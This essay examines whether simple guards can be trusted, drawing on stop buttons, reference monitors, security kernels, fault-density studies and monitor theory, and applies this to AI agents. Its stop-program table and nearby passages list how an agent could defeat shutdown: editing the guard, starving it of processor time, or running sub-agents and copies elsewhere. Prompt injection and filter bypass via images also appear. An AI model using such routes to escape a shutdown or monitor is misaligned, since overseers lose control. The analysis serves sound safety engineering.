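# How much safety weight can rest on a component because it is simple

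## The argument that a simple guard can be trusted

In safety engineering, a guard is a component meant to block, stop, contain or report dangerous behaviour by another system. Examples include the shutdown system in a nuclear reactor and the red stop button on an escalator. Four kinds are common around AI systems. A shutdown handler halts the system. For example, when an operator presses a button, a small program ends the process in which an AI agent is running. (An agent is a model with access to tools such as a browser or a file system, so it can act as well as write.) An output filter checks what the system produces before anyone receives it, and might hold back any reply containing a credit card number. A tripwire raises an alarm at a telltale event, such as an agent opening a file of fake passwords that no legitimate task requires. A sandbox confines the system, typically to a virtual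 machine with no network connection, so that its mistakes don't affect anything outside.

People build a guard to watch or limit a larger system (the guarded system) because they cannot verify that system. Sha (2008) gives a non-AI example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, in which a patient recovering from surgery can press a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

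Large language models raise the same difficulty for a different reason. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, point out that a model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's web page as one stream of text, with no unforgeable mark to tell them apart. Training can make instructions hidden in the page succeed less often, but it cannot guarantee that they fail. They propose treating the model's proposed actions as untrusted and relying on a small program outside the model to allow or deny each one. Legislators have had a similar idea. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, notes that the EU AI Act requires a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" for high-risk systems, and that a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 is called the AI Kill Switch Act.

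Sha calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a much faster one. They run the two in separate virtual machines. The fast program can rearrange the list only through a small verified routine, which prevents it from adding, deleting or changing items. The routine then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the result is out of order, or the fast program has not finished when a timer expires, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and would still be correct if a person sorting by hand replaced the fast program.

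The sorting example is convincing, but it is a favorable case because "sorted" has an exact definition, checking an answer is much easier than producing it, and a safe fallback is available. Few of the dangers that worry people about AI agents meet all three conditions.

### Six conditions

To get from "this guard is small" to "this guard will prevent the harm", six things have to hold:

1. The guard is correct, meaning that it meets its specification, the precise statement of what it must do.
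2. The specification is right: a guard that met it would in fact prevent the harm.
3. The guard is always consulted. Every relevant action passes through it, with no other route, a property that security engineers call complete mediation.
4. The guarded system cannot alter the guard, or starve it of the processor time, power or information it needs.
5. The guard's surroundings are as its designers assumed.
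6. Its response leads to a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without causing the harm.

As Rushby (1984) argued in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, "small, simple, and localized mechanisms are easier to get correct", and easier to show correct. But he was discussing the reference monitor, a 1972 idea of a guard that checks every access, which must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse. He noted that only the last of these requirements is a property of the guard itself, and that the other two are properties of its environment.

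His analogy is a set of offices where untrusted clerks fetch folders from vaults, and a guard in the hallway lets each clerk into only the vaults that clerk is permitted to enter. If a door connects the Unclassified office to the Secret office, the arrangement gives no security, however diligent the guard is.

Smallness can still help indirectly with the other conditions. Sha's group wants to put the simple controller on its own programmable chip, where operating system faults can't reach it. The protection comes from the separate chip, but a small component is easier to put on one than a large component is.

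Recent designs for AI agents are fairly open about their dependence on the environment. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that checks every effect an agent has on files, networks and other outside systems. Its guarantee that a refused effect never becomes visible outside rests on listed assumptions: the monitored channels are the only ones, the company supplying the model does not collude with the attacker, and the host computer and the monitor are both trustworthy and correct. Bhattarai and Vu prove that no output of the model can bring about an action their gate denies, but the proof assumes that the gate is correctly built and that every action passes through it.

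Complete mediation fails easily. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) observes that a check placed outside the model is impossible to bypass only on the path it covers. Bhattarai and Vu describe a text filter that correctly passes a harmless message while the attached photograph contains the dangerous request in writing. They also say that even a perfect gate leaves part of the specification problem unsolved, because a user with permission to send email can send a harmful one.

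The safe state is the part of the argument that has least to do with the guard's size. Perez notes that an abrupt stop in a chemical plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) finds a similar assumption in the common remark that one can always switch a computer off. People would have to identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to parts they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. These assumptions often hold for a model running on known infrastructure, but they are much less reliable once other people and systems have acted on its output.

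### A 20-line stop program

Suppose a 20-line program stops an AI agent when an operator presses a button. It runs on the same computer as the agent and reads the agent's process number from a file at start-up. It checks the button's signal ten times a second, and when the signal is on, it stops that process with the operating system's kill command and writes a line to a log. A competent programmer could read the program in five minutes and be nearly certain that it contains no mistake. The table lists the things the program depends on that are outside its own code.

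| Outside the 20 lines | How the stop fails there | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Nobody is watching, recognises the danger or dares to press | Surroundings |
| Button, cable and driver | The press never arrives as a signal | Surroundings |
| Power, processor, memory and firmware | The computer hangs while the agent's remote jobs continue | Surroundings |
| Language interpreter and libraries | An update changes what one of the 20 lines does | Surroundings |
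| Start-up script | It did not launch the program after the last reboot | Always consulted |
| Operating system's scheduler | The agent's workload takes all the processor time | Altered or starved |
| File permissions | The agent edits the program, or the file with the process number | Altered or starved |
| The kill command | The program lacks the right to use it on that process | Surroundings |
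| The agent's other processes | Sub-agents and copies on rented servers carry on | Always consulted |
| Service manager | It restarts the agent, as it restarts anything that dies | Surroundings |
| The meaning of "stop" | The operator wanted to halt a payment already in the bank's queue | Specification |
| Work in progress | A database stays half-moved, or a machine runs unattended | Safe state |

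Security engineers use the term trusted computing base for all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. Here it covers most of the computer, including an operating system with many millions of lines of code.

Perez gives a case in which the operator's row was the one that mattered. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. The button is about as simple as a stop mechanism gets, since the hazard was visible and no one needed permission to press it. Anyone can also press it without cause, and a sudden halt can injure riders.

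Unlike an escalator, a sufficiently capable AI agent can model its stop mechanism and act to defeat it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual answer, which is to prevent tampering by building the stop from system privileges outside the agent's reasoning loop. It also reports proposals for "undo" and rollback mechanisms, on the ground that stopping an agent is not enough if nobody can reverse what it has done.

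### Five meanings of "simple"

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes two nested sandboxes with an "extremely simple, fast, and reliable" button between them, so that an AI able to break out of the inner one can easily switch itself off before it attacks the outer one. The proposal relies heavily on the button being simple, but there is no agreed way to measure simplicity. In *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2012) acknowledge the same problem for software complexity in general. They resort to counting lines of code, a measure that has many documented problems but is no worse than the alternatives.

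In practice, "simple" covers at least five properties, and a guard can have some without the others. It may have few lines of code. It may have few internal states, the distinct configurations it can be in. Sha measures logical complexity by the number of states that someone has to check, and a couple of lines that increment a 64-bit counter have about 18 billion billion of them. A guard may have a narrow interface, with few kinds of input and output, as a chatbot does in a sense, since it takes in text and returns text. A guard may have a short specification, even if its code is long. A sorting program with thousands of lines only has to return the same items in ascending order. Or a guard may have few dependencies.

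*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) shows how far two of these can diverge. Its monitor, which checks the identity, configuration and tool use of AI agents from different organisations, takes about 350 lines of Python. It can detect an unauthorised change to an agent's model or prompt if the agent's host computer is trustworthy. If an attacker controls the host and falsifies its reports, the monitor cannot independently detect the falsification. So the guard has few lines but large dependencies, including accurate reports from machines that other organisations run. A single line that calls a trained classifier can add a dependency just as large. As *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) acknowledges, the strict enforcement then covers what happens after the classifier's verdict, but not the verdict itself.

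The stop program does well on lines of code, states (it is waiting or it has fired) and interface, but badly on dependencies. Its specification, that pressing the button stops the agent, is also short, but partly because nobody has decided exactly what "agent" and "stops" mean, such as whether a sub-agent on another server counts.

Few lines and few states make a guard's correctness easier to show. A narrow interface leaves fewer routes for tampering, and a short specification gives more people a chance to spot its errors. Few dependencies mean fewer assumptions about the surroundings. None of these properties shows whether the guard's response leads to a safe state, because that depends on what the guarded system was doing at the time.

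Sha also uses "simple" in a way that fits none of the five. The Boeing 777 has an elaborate normal flight controller and a secondary one based on control laws developed for the 747. Sha counts the secondary controller as simple because those laws had been in use for over 25 years and engineers understood them well. That service record is a good reason to trust the controller, but a newly written guard has no service record, even if it is short.

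Wassyng and colleagues conjecture a "conservation of complexity", in which dividing a program into modules simplifies each module but makes the interactions between them more complex. They think designers can avoid this by separating a guard so thoroughly that it hardly interacts with the rest of the system, as Canadian regulations require for reactor safety systems. Even such a guard is simple only in comparison with what it is separated from. The safety systems at the Darlington nuclear plant had tens of thousands of lines of code, while the control system had hundreds of thousands.

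### Guarding the AI or assuring it

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish component failures from system failures. In a component failure, a part departs from its required behaviour. In a system failure, every part meets its requirements and the harm comes from an interaction nobody anticipated, often because the designers drew the system's boundary too narrowly. Their examples include Three Mile Island.

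Keeping the stop program small makes it less likely to crash, which would be a component failure. But small size doesn't prevent the service manager from promptly restarting the agent after the stop program kills it. In that case, both programs have met their specifications and the agent is still running. No one would find this fault by reading the stop program's 20 lines, because it lies in how the two programs interact.

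Bloomfield and Rushby nonetheless favour guards, for strong reasons. They contrast two perspectives. The "dependability" perspective is to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with a hierarchy of less complex systems, some of them conventionally engineered to a very high standard. The "trustworthiness" perspective is to try to assure the AI itself, through training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination. They treat these as ends of a spectrum and place themselves near the dependability end.

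The main argument for trusting a simple guard is that high confidence in a component requires near-complete understanding of how it works, and trained networks are too opaque for that. Testing cannot replace this understanding. If a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Showing by tests alone that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, the standard for catastrophic failures in airliners, would take around 115,000 years. Engineers can examine the design of a conventional guard, however, and if the guard is probably free of faults, a probability model that needs only weak assumptions about the AI can support strong claims about the whole system. Guardrails inside the AI do not offer this, because they share its perception of the world and its mistakes.

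A guard needs accurate information about the system and its surroundings, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede that in many systems only AI can provide it. An unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace is an easy case, because an ordinary navigation system can detect a violation and ordinary guidance can override the AI. A self-driving car is harder to guard. Its guard may contain flawless rules about braking distance, but it relies on AI to locate pedestrians, and "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". Emergency braking triggered by conventional sensors avoids this dependence, but it is crude and doesn't address hazards other than forward collisions.

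They say they are torn between guards they could assure but whose interventions may be unacceptable, and guards that are acceptable but that they cannot assure. Their compromise is to layer the two, with AI-based guards handling most situations so that the crude backup seldom has to act. Sometimes designers can change the task instead, for example by giving a driverless bus its own isolated track.

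General-purpose language models are harder still to guard, because the guard has to perceive a social context. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a request to rewrite a passage, which may come from someone improving their English or from a plagiarist. The guard can't tell which from the passage itself. They conclude that guards built on such general rules can have only weak assurance. The 20-line stop program avoids this problem because it only has to detect a button press. It relies on the operator to notice, in time to press the button, that an agent is doing something dangerous.

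## Small size, testing and fault counts

Rushby claimed that small mechanisms are easier to get correct and easier to show correct. The second claim matters because attacking a system can reveal flaws but can't show that none remain. Ordinary testing has the same weakness unless testers can run every case the component could ever meet and check every answer.

### When every case can be tested

A device with 16 on-off inputs and no memory, such as an interlock that reads 16 switches and either allows a machine to start or blocks it, has 2^16 = 65,536 possible input combinations. At a thousand tests a second, a test rig can try them all in just over a minute. Each extra input doubles the time, so with 32 inputs the same rig needs about fifty days.

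A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38, even if its code is a single line that adds the numbers together. A computer running a billion tests a second would need around 10^22 years to try them all, which is several hundred billion times the age of the universe. An output filter has even more possible inputs, because there are more than 10^141 different strings of 100 lower-case letters and the filter has to handle much longer messages.

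Memory multiplies the number of test cases again, because the same input can produce different results depending on what happened before. Suppose the interlock gains a 32-bit counter that records how often it has blocked the machine. A full test now has to try every input combination with every counter value. That makes 2^48 cases, or about 281 trillion, and the rig that took a minute before now needs almost 9,000 years. In general, *n* bits of input and *m* bits of memory give 2^(*n*+*m*) cases.

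Even that figure holds only if the testers can set the counter to any value. If they can only work the switches, they have to test sequences of inputs. There are 4.3 billion sequences of two inputs and 281 trillion of three, and to find a fault that appears when the counter overflows, they would need a sequence more than four billion steps long.

The 20-line stop program does very well by this measure, because two states and an on-off signal give its logic only four cases. But those cases leave out everything the program depends on outside its own code, and an exhaustive test covers only the inputs somebody thought to list.

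### How regulators define "simple"

DO-254, the design standard for electronic hardware in aircraft, divides devices into simple and complex. *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, classes a custom chip as simple only if a "comprehensive combination of deterministic tests and analyses" can ensure that it works correctly, with no anomalous behaviour, under all foreseeable operating conditions. The applicant judges this by the number and simplicity of the chip's functions and interfaces, the number of independent clocks, the number of states and transitions, and how independently the parts work. These criteria do not include lines of code. The FAA also warns that an item made entirely of simple items may itself be complex.

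Classifying a device as simple reduces the applicant's paperwork, but the applicant still has to define the device's functions, verify them completely, control its versions and check that the manufactured device matches the design.

Under DO-254's definition, designers would have to show that people can verify a guard before they could call it simple. They tend to argue in the opposite direction, that people can verify a guard because it is simple.

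The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a stricter rule for a different purpose. A reactor's protection system usually has several redundant channels, so that one broken part can't disable it. But if all the channels run the same software, one design mistake can make them all fail together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The usual remedy is a backup of a different design. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Diversity and Defense-in-Depth* (2012) allowed applicants to dismiss the problem without such a backup if the system was simple enough to be "100% tested", meaning they had tried every combination of inputs and every sequence of device states and verified every output.

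The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) gives the requirement in more detail. Testing must cover every possible sequence of inputs, every path through the logic, every transition between operating modes, and the full range of each analogue input, including values above and below the normal limits. The tested system must also accurately represent the one the plant will install. This last condition matters for AI guards because testing the stop program on a developer's laptop shows little about how it behaves on a heavily loaded server.

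Very few devices pass the NRC's 100% testing rule. *Realization of an Automated T-way Combinatorial Software Testing Approach* (Elks, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) says the rule "has never proven to be practical" for a typical control device, because there are too many inputs and states. The paper examines a substitute that needs fewer tests: testing every combination of a few inputs at a time. With four settings that have three values each, an exhaustive test takes 81 runs, but nine well-chosen runs cover every pair of values for any two settings.

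The case for this shortcut rests on failure statistics. In one set of NASA data that they cite, a single input value triggered 67% of failures, combinations of up to two values accounted for 93%, and combinations of up to three for 98%. No failure in any application they surveyed needed more than six. This is good evidence about failures that people run into by accident, but weaker evidence for a guard that faces an attacker or an AI agent looking for a way round it, because either could search for the rare combination that the testers skipped.

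Exhaustive testing also can't catch errors in the specification. The NRC's 2012 guidance notes that some so-called software errors are errors in the requirements. If the requirements give the wrong trip temperature, a device that trips at that temperature passes every test.

### Do small modules have fewer faults?

For guards that are too large to test exhaustively, the argument from size relies on average bug rates. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives the usual rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines of code. At that rate, a 20-line program has an expected 0.02 to 0.06 bugs, the 350-line monitor for AI agents described earlier has about 0.35 to 1, and a 10,000-line operating system kernel has 10 to 30. Smaller programs therefore have far fewer expected bugs, but even a program of a few hundred lines is quite likely to contain one.

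This calculation assumes that the rate is the same in small pieces of code as in large ones, which researchers have disagreed about for decades. *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software* (El-Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues, 2000) reviews the dispute. Several studies had found more faults per line in small modules. At Siemens, for example, components of under 70 lines had a higher fault density than larger ones. Les Hatton argued that the best size was 200 to 400 lines in any programming language, and that density rose on either side. His explanation was that larger pieces overflow a programmer's short-term memory while much smaller ones use it inefficiently (quoted in the forum post *Software errors and working memory*). In a later paper, Hatton called any approach that can break a system into large numbers of small components "fundamentally wrong". But Fenton and Ohlsson found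 no obvious relationship between size and fault density in a system at Ericsson.

El-Emam and colleagues think small modules appear to have a higher fault density because of how density is calculated. Fault density is the number of faults divided by size, so a plot of density against size has size on both axes. Unless faults increase faster than size, the curve will tend to slope downwards, even if faults and size are unrelated.

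Malaiya (2020) reasonably replies in *Module Size & Defect Density* that if the number of faults in a module did not depend on its size, small modules really would have more faults per line, and splitting up a program would add faults. His model gives each module, however short, some faults that come from its connections to other modules.

An invented example shows why both sides have a point. Suppose each module has on average half a fault in its connections, plus five faults per thousand lines. A 20-line module then averages 0.6 faults and a 2,000-line module averages 10.5. The small module's fault density is almost six times as high, but anyone relying on a single module should still choose the small one. If designers replace the 2,000-line module with a hundred 20-line modules, however, they end up with 60 faults on average. A single short guard therefore benefits from being small, but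 a guard made of a hundred short checks may not. This is close to the "conservation of complexity" that Wassyng and colleagues proposed.

El-Emam and colleagues also tested whether the risk of faults jumps once a class (a unit of object-oriented code) passes a particular size. In two C++ systems and one Java system, using four measures of size, they found a continuous relationship between size and faults, with no threshold. This undercuts the many coding standards that set a maximum module length, often 100 or 200 statements, and it means that staying under such a limit doesn't make a guard safe.

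More elaborate measures of complexity have not predicted faults much better than line counts. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* lists the evidence for common hypotheses about software faults. It finds no support for the hypothesis that cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code, predicts fault-prone modules better than size does.

All these studies are limited because they count only the faults people found. The Shape of Code's *impact of function size on number of reported faults* (2020) points out that people experience a fault only when the code contains a mistake and something triggers it. Large modules may look better than small ones because testers covered less of them and because mistakes are easier to spot in small modules. The problem is more serious for guards, since most of them are idle nearly all the time. A guard may have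 no recorded faults only because it has seldom had to act.

### What a small kernel would have changed in Linux

In *The Jury Is In* (2018), Biggs, Lee and Heiser tried to measure the security benefit of a small trusted core directly. In Linux, device drivers, file systems and network code all run inside the kernel, the part of the operating system with full control of the machine, so a flaw in any of them can give an attacker that control. A microkernel system keeps only the essential mechanisms in the kernel and runs the rest as separate programs with limited rights. Linux had about 26 million lines of code at the time, while seL4, the microkernel the study used as its model, had about 9,000.

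They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities that a public database rated critical as of late 2017. For each, they asked what an attacker could have done to a security-critical application if the same services had run on a microkernel. They assumed that the application had no bugs and needed the network, stored files and the display. They had too little information to classify three of the vulnerabilities, and classified the other 112 as follows.

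| Effect of the microkernel design | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated by the design alone | 33 | 29% |
| Eliminated only if the kernel is also formally verified | 12 | 11% |
| Reduced to loss of one service | 19 | 17% |
| Reduced, but data could still leak or change | 43 | 38% |
| Unaffected | 5 | 4% |

The main result is that 96% of the vulnerabilities would no longer have been critical. The 43 in the fourth row make up a large part of that 96%, and they could still have let an attacker read or alter the application's data.

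The numbers also depend on judgement. Two authors classified each vulnerability independently and a third settled disagreements, but the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed. One of the authors, Heiser, is also a developer of seL4. The study compares Linux with a hypothetical system that does everything Linux does, and it assumes that programmers write applications to take full advantage of the separation, which Biggs and colleagues call "clearly a best-case scenario". It doesn't count any new flaws that the hypothetical system would have had, although Heiser's 2026 article mentions critical vulnerabilities in three commercial operating systems built on microkernels.

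Not all of the benefit comes from small size. One of the 33 vulnerabilities in the first row was an arithmetic mistake in a driver for wireless devices. On a microkernel, the driver would contain the same mistake but run as a separate program with few rights, so the application would be unaffected. This benefit comes from separation, which doesn't make the code more correct. The 12 vulnerabilities in the second row involve work that even a microkernel has to do itself, such as managing memory. According to the paper, the proof removes these flaws, rather than the small size.

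Small programs are easier to verify, however. According to Heiser, the effort grows with the square of the length of the specification, so a specification ten times as long takes about a hundred times the work. This seems a better reason to keep a guard small than anything in the fault counts. A small guard may still contain a bug, but people can examine it with methods that would be impractical on a large one.

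### A flaw in binary search

Short code can contain bugs even after close examination. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the item, and repeating. It takes about 15 lines, and nearly every programmer learns it. Jon Bentley proved a version correct and tested it in *Programming Pearls*, but Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reports that it contained a bug that went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch had written the same bug into Java's standard library, where it broke someone's program about nine years later.

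The mistake is in the line that finds the middle by adding the lowest and highest positions and halving the sum. This is mathematically correct, but in Java an ordinary whole number can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. In a list of 1.5 billion entries, if the item is in the upper half, the second step adds 750,000,000 to 1,499,999,999. The sum wraps round, and after halving it the program looks for an entry at a position of about minus one billion.

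Bentley's proof treated the computer's numbers as if they were the whole numbers of mathematics. His tests could have exposed the difference only with a list of around a billion entries, which Bloch says was inconceivable in the 1980s. By 2006 lists of that size were common at Google. The 15 lines had not changed, but they relied on an unwritten assumption about the size of the list that no longer held. Of the six conditions, the failure concerns the surroundings as much as correctness. A guard that used this routine to look up names in a list of protected files would have worked correctly as long as the list stayed short.

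The repair is one line, but Bloch said only that he strongly suspected the corrected program was free of bugs. His caution was justified, because the replacement line he first published for C and C++ relied on behaviour that the language standard does not guarantee. He corrected it in 2008 after a reader, Antoine Trux, pointed this out.

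## Reference monitors and security kernels

Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. The Military Airlift Command, for example, had mostly unclassified missions but occasionally secret ones, and wanted to handle both on mainframes that uncleared staff could also use (Lipner, 2015, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*).

The usual way to test a computer's security was to have a "tiger team" of experts try to break in, after which the manufacturer repaired the flaws they found. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) reported that every known tiger team had succeeded. Even a failed attack would have proved little, because the outcome depended on who was on the team. Irvine's *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education* notes that the repairs usually introduced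 new flaws, which the teams quickly exploited. Tinto's *The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems* (1992) points out that nobody could say when the process was complete.

### The 1972 requirements

Anderson's panel concluded that designers had to build security in from the start, and proposed the reference monitor as the way to do it. The monitor's requirements cover three of the six conditions: complete mediation, protection from tampering and correctness. For correctness, the monitor had to be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" that were demonstrably complete. By this standard, a monitor is small enough if people can analyse all of it, however many lines of code it has.

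The reference monitor concept doesn't establish whether the specification is right. Irvine says it doesn't address whether an organisation has chosen an appropriate policy.

Schell, Downey and Popek (1973), in *Preliminary Notes on the Design of Secure Military Computer Systems*, expected that testers could check the kernel's basic operations by enumeration, the exhaustive testing that later proved impractical for most devices. They also expected that most changes elsewhere in the system would not require recertifying the kernel. They were optimistic partly because the rule was simple, mainly a comparison of a user's clearance with a document's classification. They set aside problems that would require the system to understand how people would use the information. On that basis, they hoped to have secure shared systems within a few years.

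In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT gave the name "economy of mechanism" to the rule that a design should be as simple and small as possible. Although this is good advice for any software, they thought it especially important for protection, because people doing ordinary work notice missing features but seldom notice flaws that allow improper access. Engineers therefore have to look for such flaws by reading the code line by line, which is practical only if there isn't much of it. Nibaldi (1979), in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, applied the principle to the kernel's own defences. Ideally, the kernel protects itself with the same mechanism that protects everyone's files, so engineers don't have to check a second one.

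### One file request

A security kernel is the hardware and software that implement a reference monitor. Walker describes how a file request passes through a security kernel in *The advent of trusted computer operating systems*, and Nibaldi explains the hardware checks. Suppose a user with Secret clearance runs a program that needs to read a Confidential file.

1. When the user logs in, trusted software checks the password and labels the user's process, meaning the running program, as Secret. The process cannot change this label.
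2. The program calls the operating system to open the file for reading. An untrusted layer, the emulator, provides the usual operating system functions and translates the call into one the kernel accepts.
3. The kernel call switches the processor into a privileged mode, in which it runs the kernel's code.
4. The kernel compares the two labels. A process may read a file at its own level or below, so a Secret process may read a Confidential file. The kernel also checks that this particular user has permission.
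5. The kernel sets up a descriptor, a hardware record of where the data starts in memory, how long it is and what the process may do with it. Here the process may only read.
6. Each time the program uses the data, the processor checks the address and the type of access against the descriptor. It aborts any attempt to write or to read past the end.

The kernel's software decides once, and the hardware then enforces that decision on every access. A bug in the emulator could make the program crash or open the wrong file, but couldn't get the program past step 4.

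If the same program tried to write to the Confidential file, the kernel would block it. A process may write only at its own level or above, even if its user is loyal, because a malicious routine hidden in the program could otherwise copy Secret text into a file that people with lower clearance can read.

A kernel's security depends on more than its source code. Walker listed what else has to be right, from the security policy, the specification and the compiler to the circuits and the physics of the devices. He rated errors in the specification and the source code as the greatest risks. Nobody could yet verify a compiler, so developers had to rely on testing it.

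### Attempts to build one

The most ambitious early project would have rebuilt Multics, a large time-sharing system, around a security kernel. According to Lipner, some senior Air Force officials thought industry would solve any problem worth solving, and the project never received full funding. It ended in 1976, early in the design phase, so it provides little evidence about whether the approach would have worked.

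Ford Aerospace began building KSOS, a kernel-based system compatible with Unix, in 1978. It ran on the PDP-11, a minicomputer whose disks and other devices could write directly into memory without going through the checks in step 6. The developers therefore had to put all the device drivers inside the kernel and trust them. Honeywell avoided this on its Scomp system by adding hardware that also checked the devices' memory accesses. The minimum size of a kernel therefore depended partly on the hardware it ran on.

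In 1983 the US Department of Defense published evaluation criteria for secure systems, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover. Its ratings ran from D, for minimal protection, up to A1. The two highest ratings, B3 and A1, required designers to make a significant effort to minimise the complexity of the trusted computing base and to exclude from it anything that protection didn't require.

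An A1 rating also required a mathematical model of the security policy, a formal specification of the system's design, and a proof that the specification satisfied the model. For the code, an informal argument that it matched the specification was enough. Lipner notes that earlier drafts included a higher class, A2, which required verification of the source code. The published version mentioned this only as a future possibility. The proofs about seL4's code came decades later.

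A 1982 draft named KSOS and Scomp among the likely A1 systems. Scomp earned the rating, but KSOS had not completed an evaluation by 1990. Lipner tabulates 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same product. Only four were at A1, while 60 were at C2 or B1, which didn't require a security kernel.

Digital Equipment Corporation nearly added a large commercial product to the list. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, describes a kernel that divided one VAX computer into several simulated ones, each running an ordinary operating system. Breaking into one of those operating systems did not endanger the kernel or the other simulated machines, except those sharing a disk with it. On a typical day, about 40 engineers and managers worked on a machine running the kernel, which had between 30% and 90% of the normal system's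 capacity.

The kernel had 48,785 executable statements. If each statement counts as a line, the rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines would predict about 49 to 146 bugs. Karger and colleagues estimated that the formal specification would take about 12,400 lines. Writing it had already exposed several bugs, but they acknowledged that a successful proof would not rule out others in the code.

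Digital cancelled the evaluation in 1990 because the market was too small. Lipner, who had helped conceive the project, attributes the general shortage of such systems largely to weak demand. Irvine blames customers who didn't know better and managers who therefore saw no reason to pay for security. Both had a professional stake in the approach. Usability was also a problem. Lipner reports that a message system based on the kernel's read and write rules was almost unusable when the US Navy tried it out.

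### Trusted processes

The rules interfere with ordinary work. For example, a program that manages the queue for a shared printer has to read documents at every level, so it runs as Top Secret. After printing a Confidential document, it needs to delete the queued copy, but deleting a file counts as writing to it, and a Top Secret process may not write to a Confidential file.

Designers worked around such problems with trusted processes, which were programs outside the kernel that were allowed to break some of its rules. Nibaldi gives the example of a program that lets a user lower the classification of an extract when the extract contains nothing secret.

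In 1981 Rushby objected that trusted processes undermined the case for the kernel. A proof that the kernel enforces the rules establishes little about the whole system if other programs are allowed to break them, because people must then trust the kernel, all those programs and the way they interact. Nibaldi had already recognised part of the problem: each trusted process needs its own model of which rules it may break and its own proof, and both become more complex as its duties grow. Lipner observes that systems without such exceptions were unusable, so removing them was not an option.

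Rushby proposed a separation kernel, which has the much narrower task of making one computer behave like several separate computers, connected only by the channels its designers have specified. It does not need to interpret labels such as "Secret". The printer program would run on one of these separate computers, and people would still have to verify that it kept documents apart. But they could state that requirement directly instead of describing the program as an exception to the security kernel's rule.

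Rushby developed the idea in 1984 with more examples from his imaginary office. If the office has a single telephone line, someone has to establish each caller's clearance and connect the call to the right room. The hallway guard could also do this, but checking callers has little in common with controlling access to vaults, so a separate, trusted operator is better. If the corridor from an office leads only to the vaults its clerks may enter, the building's layout enforces the rule and no guard is needed.

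This narrows the kernel's job without necessarily reducing the total amount of trusted code. Rushby still counts the operator and the other trusted specialists as part of the trusted computing base. The benefit is that people can examine each part in relative isolation, but they also have to show that the parts work together. Tinto warns that "composition does not occur by accident". Designers need to start with a policy for the whole system, divide it among the parts, and then check that the parts together enforce it.

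### What a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect monitor can enforce only certain kinds of rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examined monitors that track a program's steps as it runs and stop it when it is about to break a rule, a class that includes security kernels, reference monitors and firewalls. Such a monitor's decisions can depend on what the program has done so far, but not on what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

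Write *p*(*r*) for "run *r* obeys the rule", where a run is the sequence of steps a program takes. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

- A program satisfies the policy exactly when *p*(*r*) is true for every run *r* it can produce, judging each run by itself.
- If *p* is false for a partial run, it stays false however the run continues.
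- If *p*(*r*) is false, then *p* is already false after some finite number of steps of *r*.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, which are rules that some definite bad thing must never happen. One example, adapted from Schneider, is "never send anything after reading a secret", which a monitor with two states can enforce.

| Current state | Program reads a secret | Program sends a message | Any other step |
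|---|---|---|---|
| No secret read | Allow; change to "secret read" | Allow | Allow |
| Secret read | Allow | Stop the program | Allow |

If a program sends a greeting, reads a secret, adds two numbers and then tries to send the result, the monitor allows the first three steps and stops the program before the fourth. The logic has six cases, so a reader can check them all.

It is hard to decide what counts as sending. Schneider notes that a program may have many ways to send messages, some hard to find, and the monitor's designers have to identify every one. The monitor also has to be able to stop the program, and some safety properties can't be enforced that way. For example, halting a program can't guarantee that a user never waits more than ten seconds for a file, because the clock keeps running.

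A rule that a seller must eventually deliver after receiving payment fails the third condition. The seller might still deliver no matter how long the customer has waited, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Monitors that can insert or suppress actions, as well as stop the program, can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

Information flow fails the first condition. Suppose two programs each read a secret bit. The first always sends "noon". The second sends "noon" if the bit is 1 and "midnight" if it is 0. When the bit is 1, both programs send "noon", but only the second reveals anything about the bit. A monitor that records reads and messages produces the same record for both runs. Determining whether "noon" reveals the secret also requires knowing what the program would have sent if the bit had been 0.

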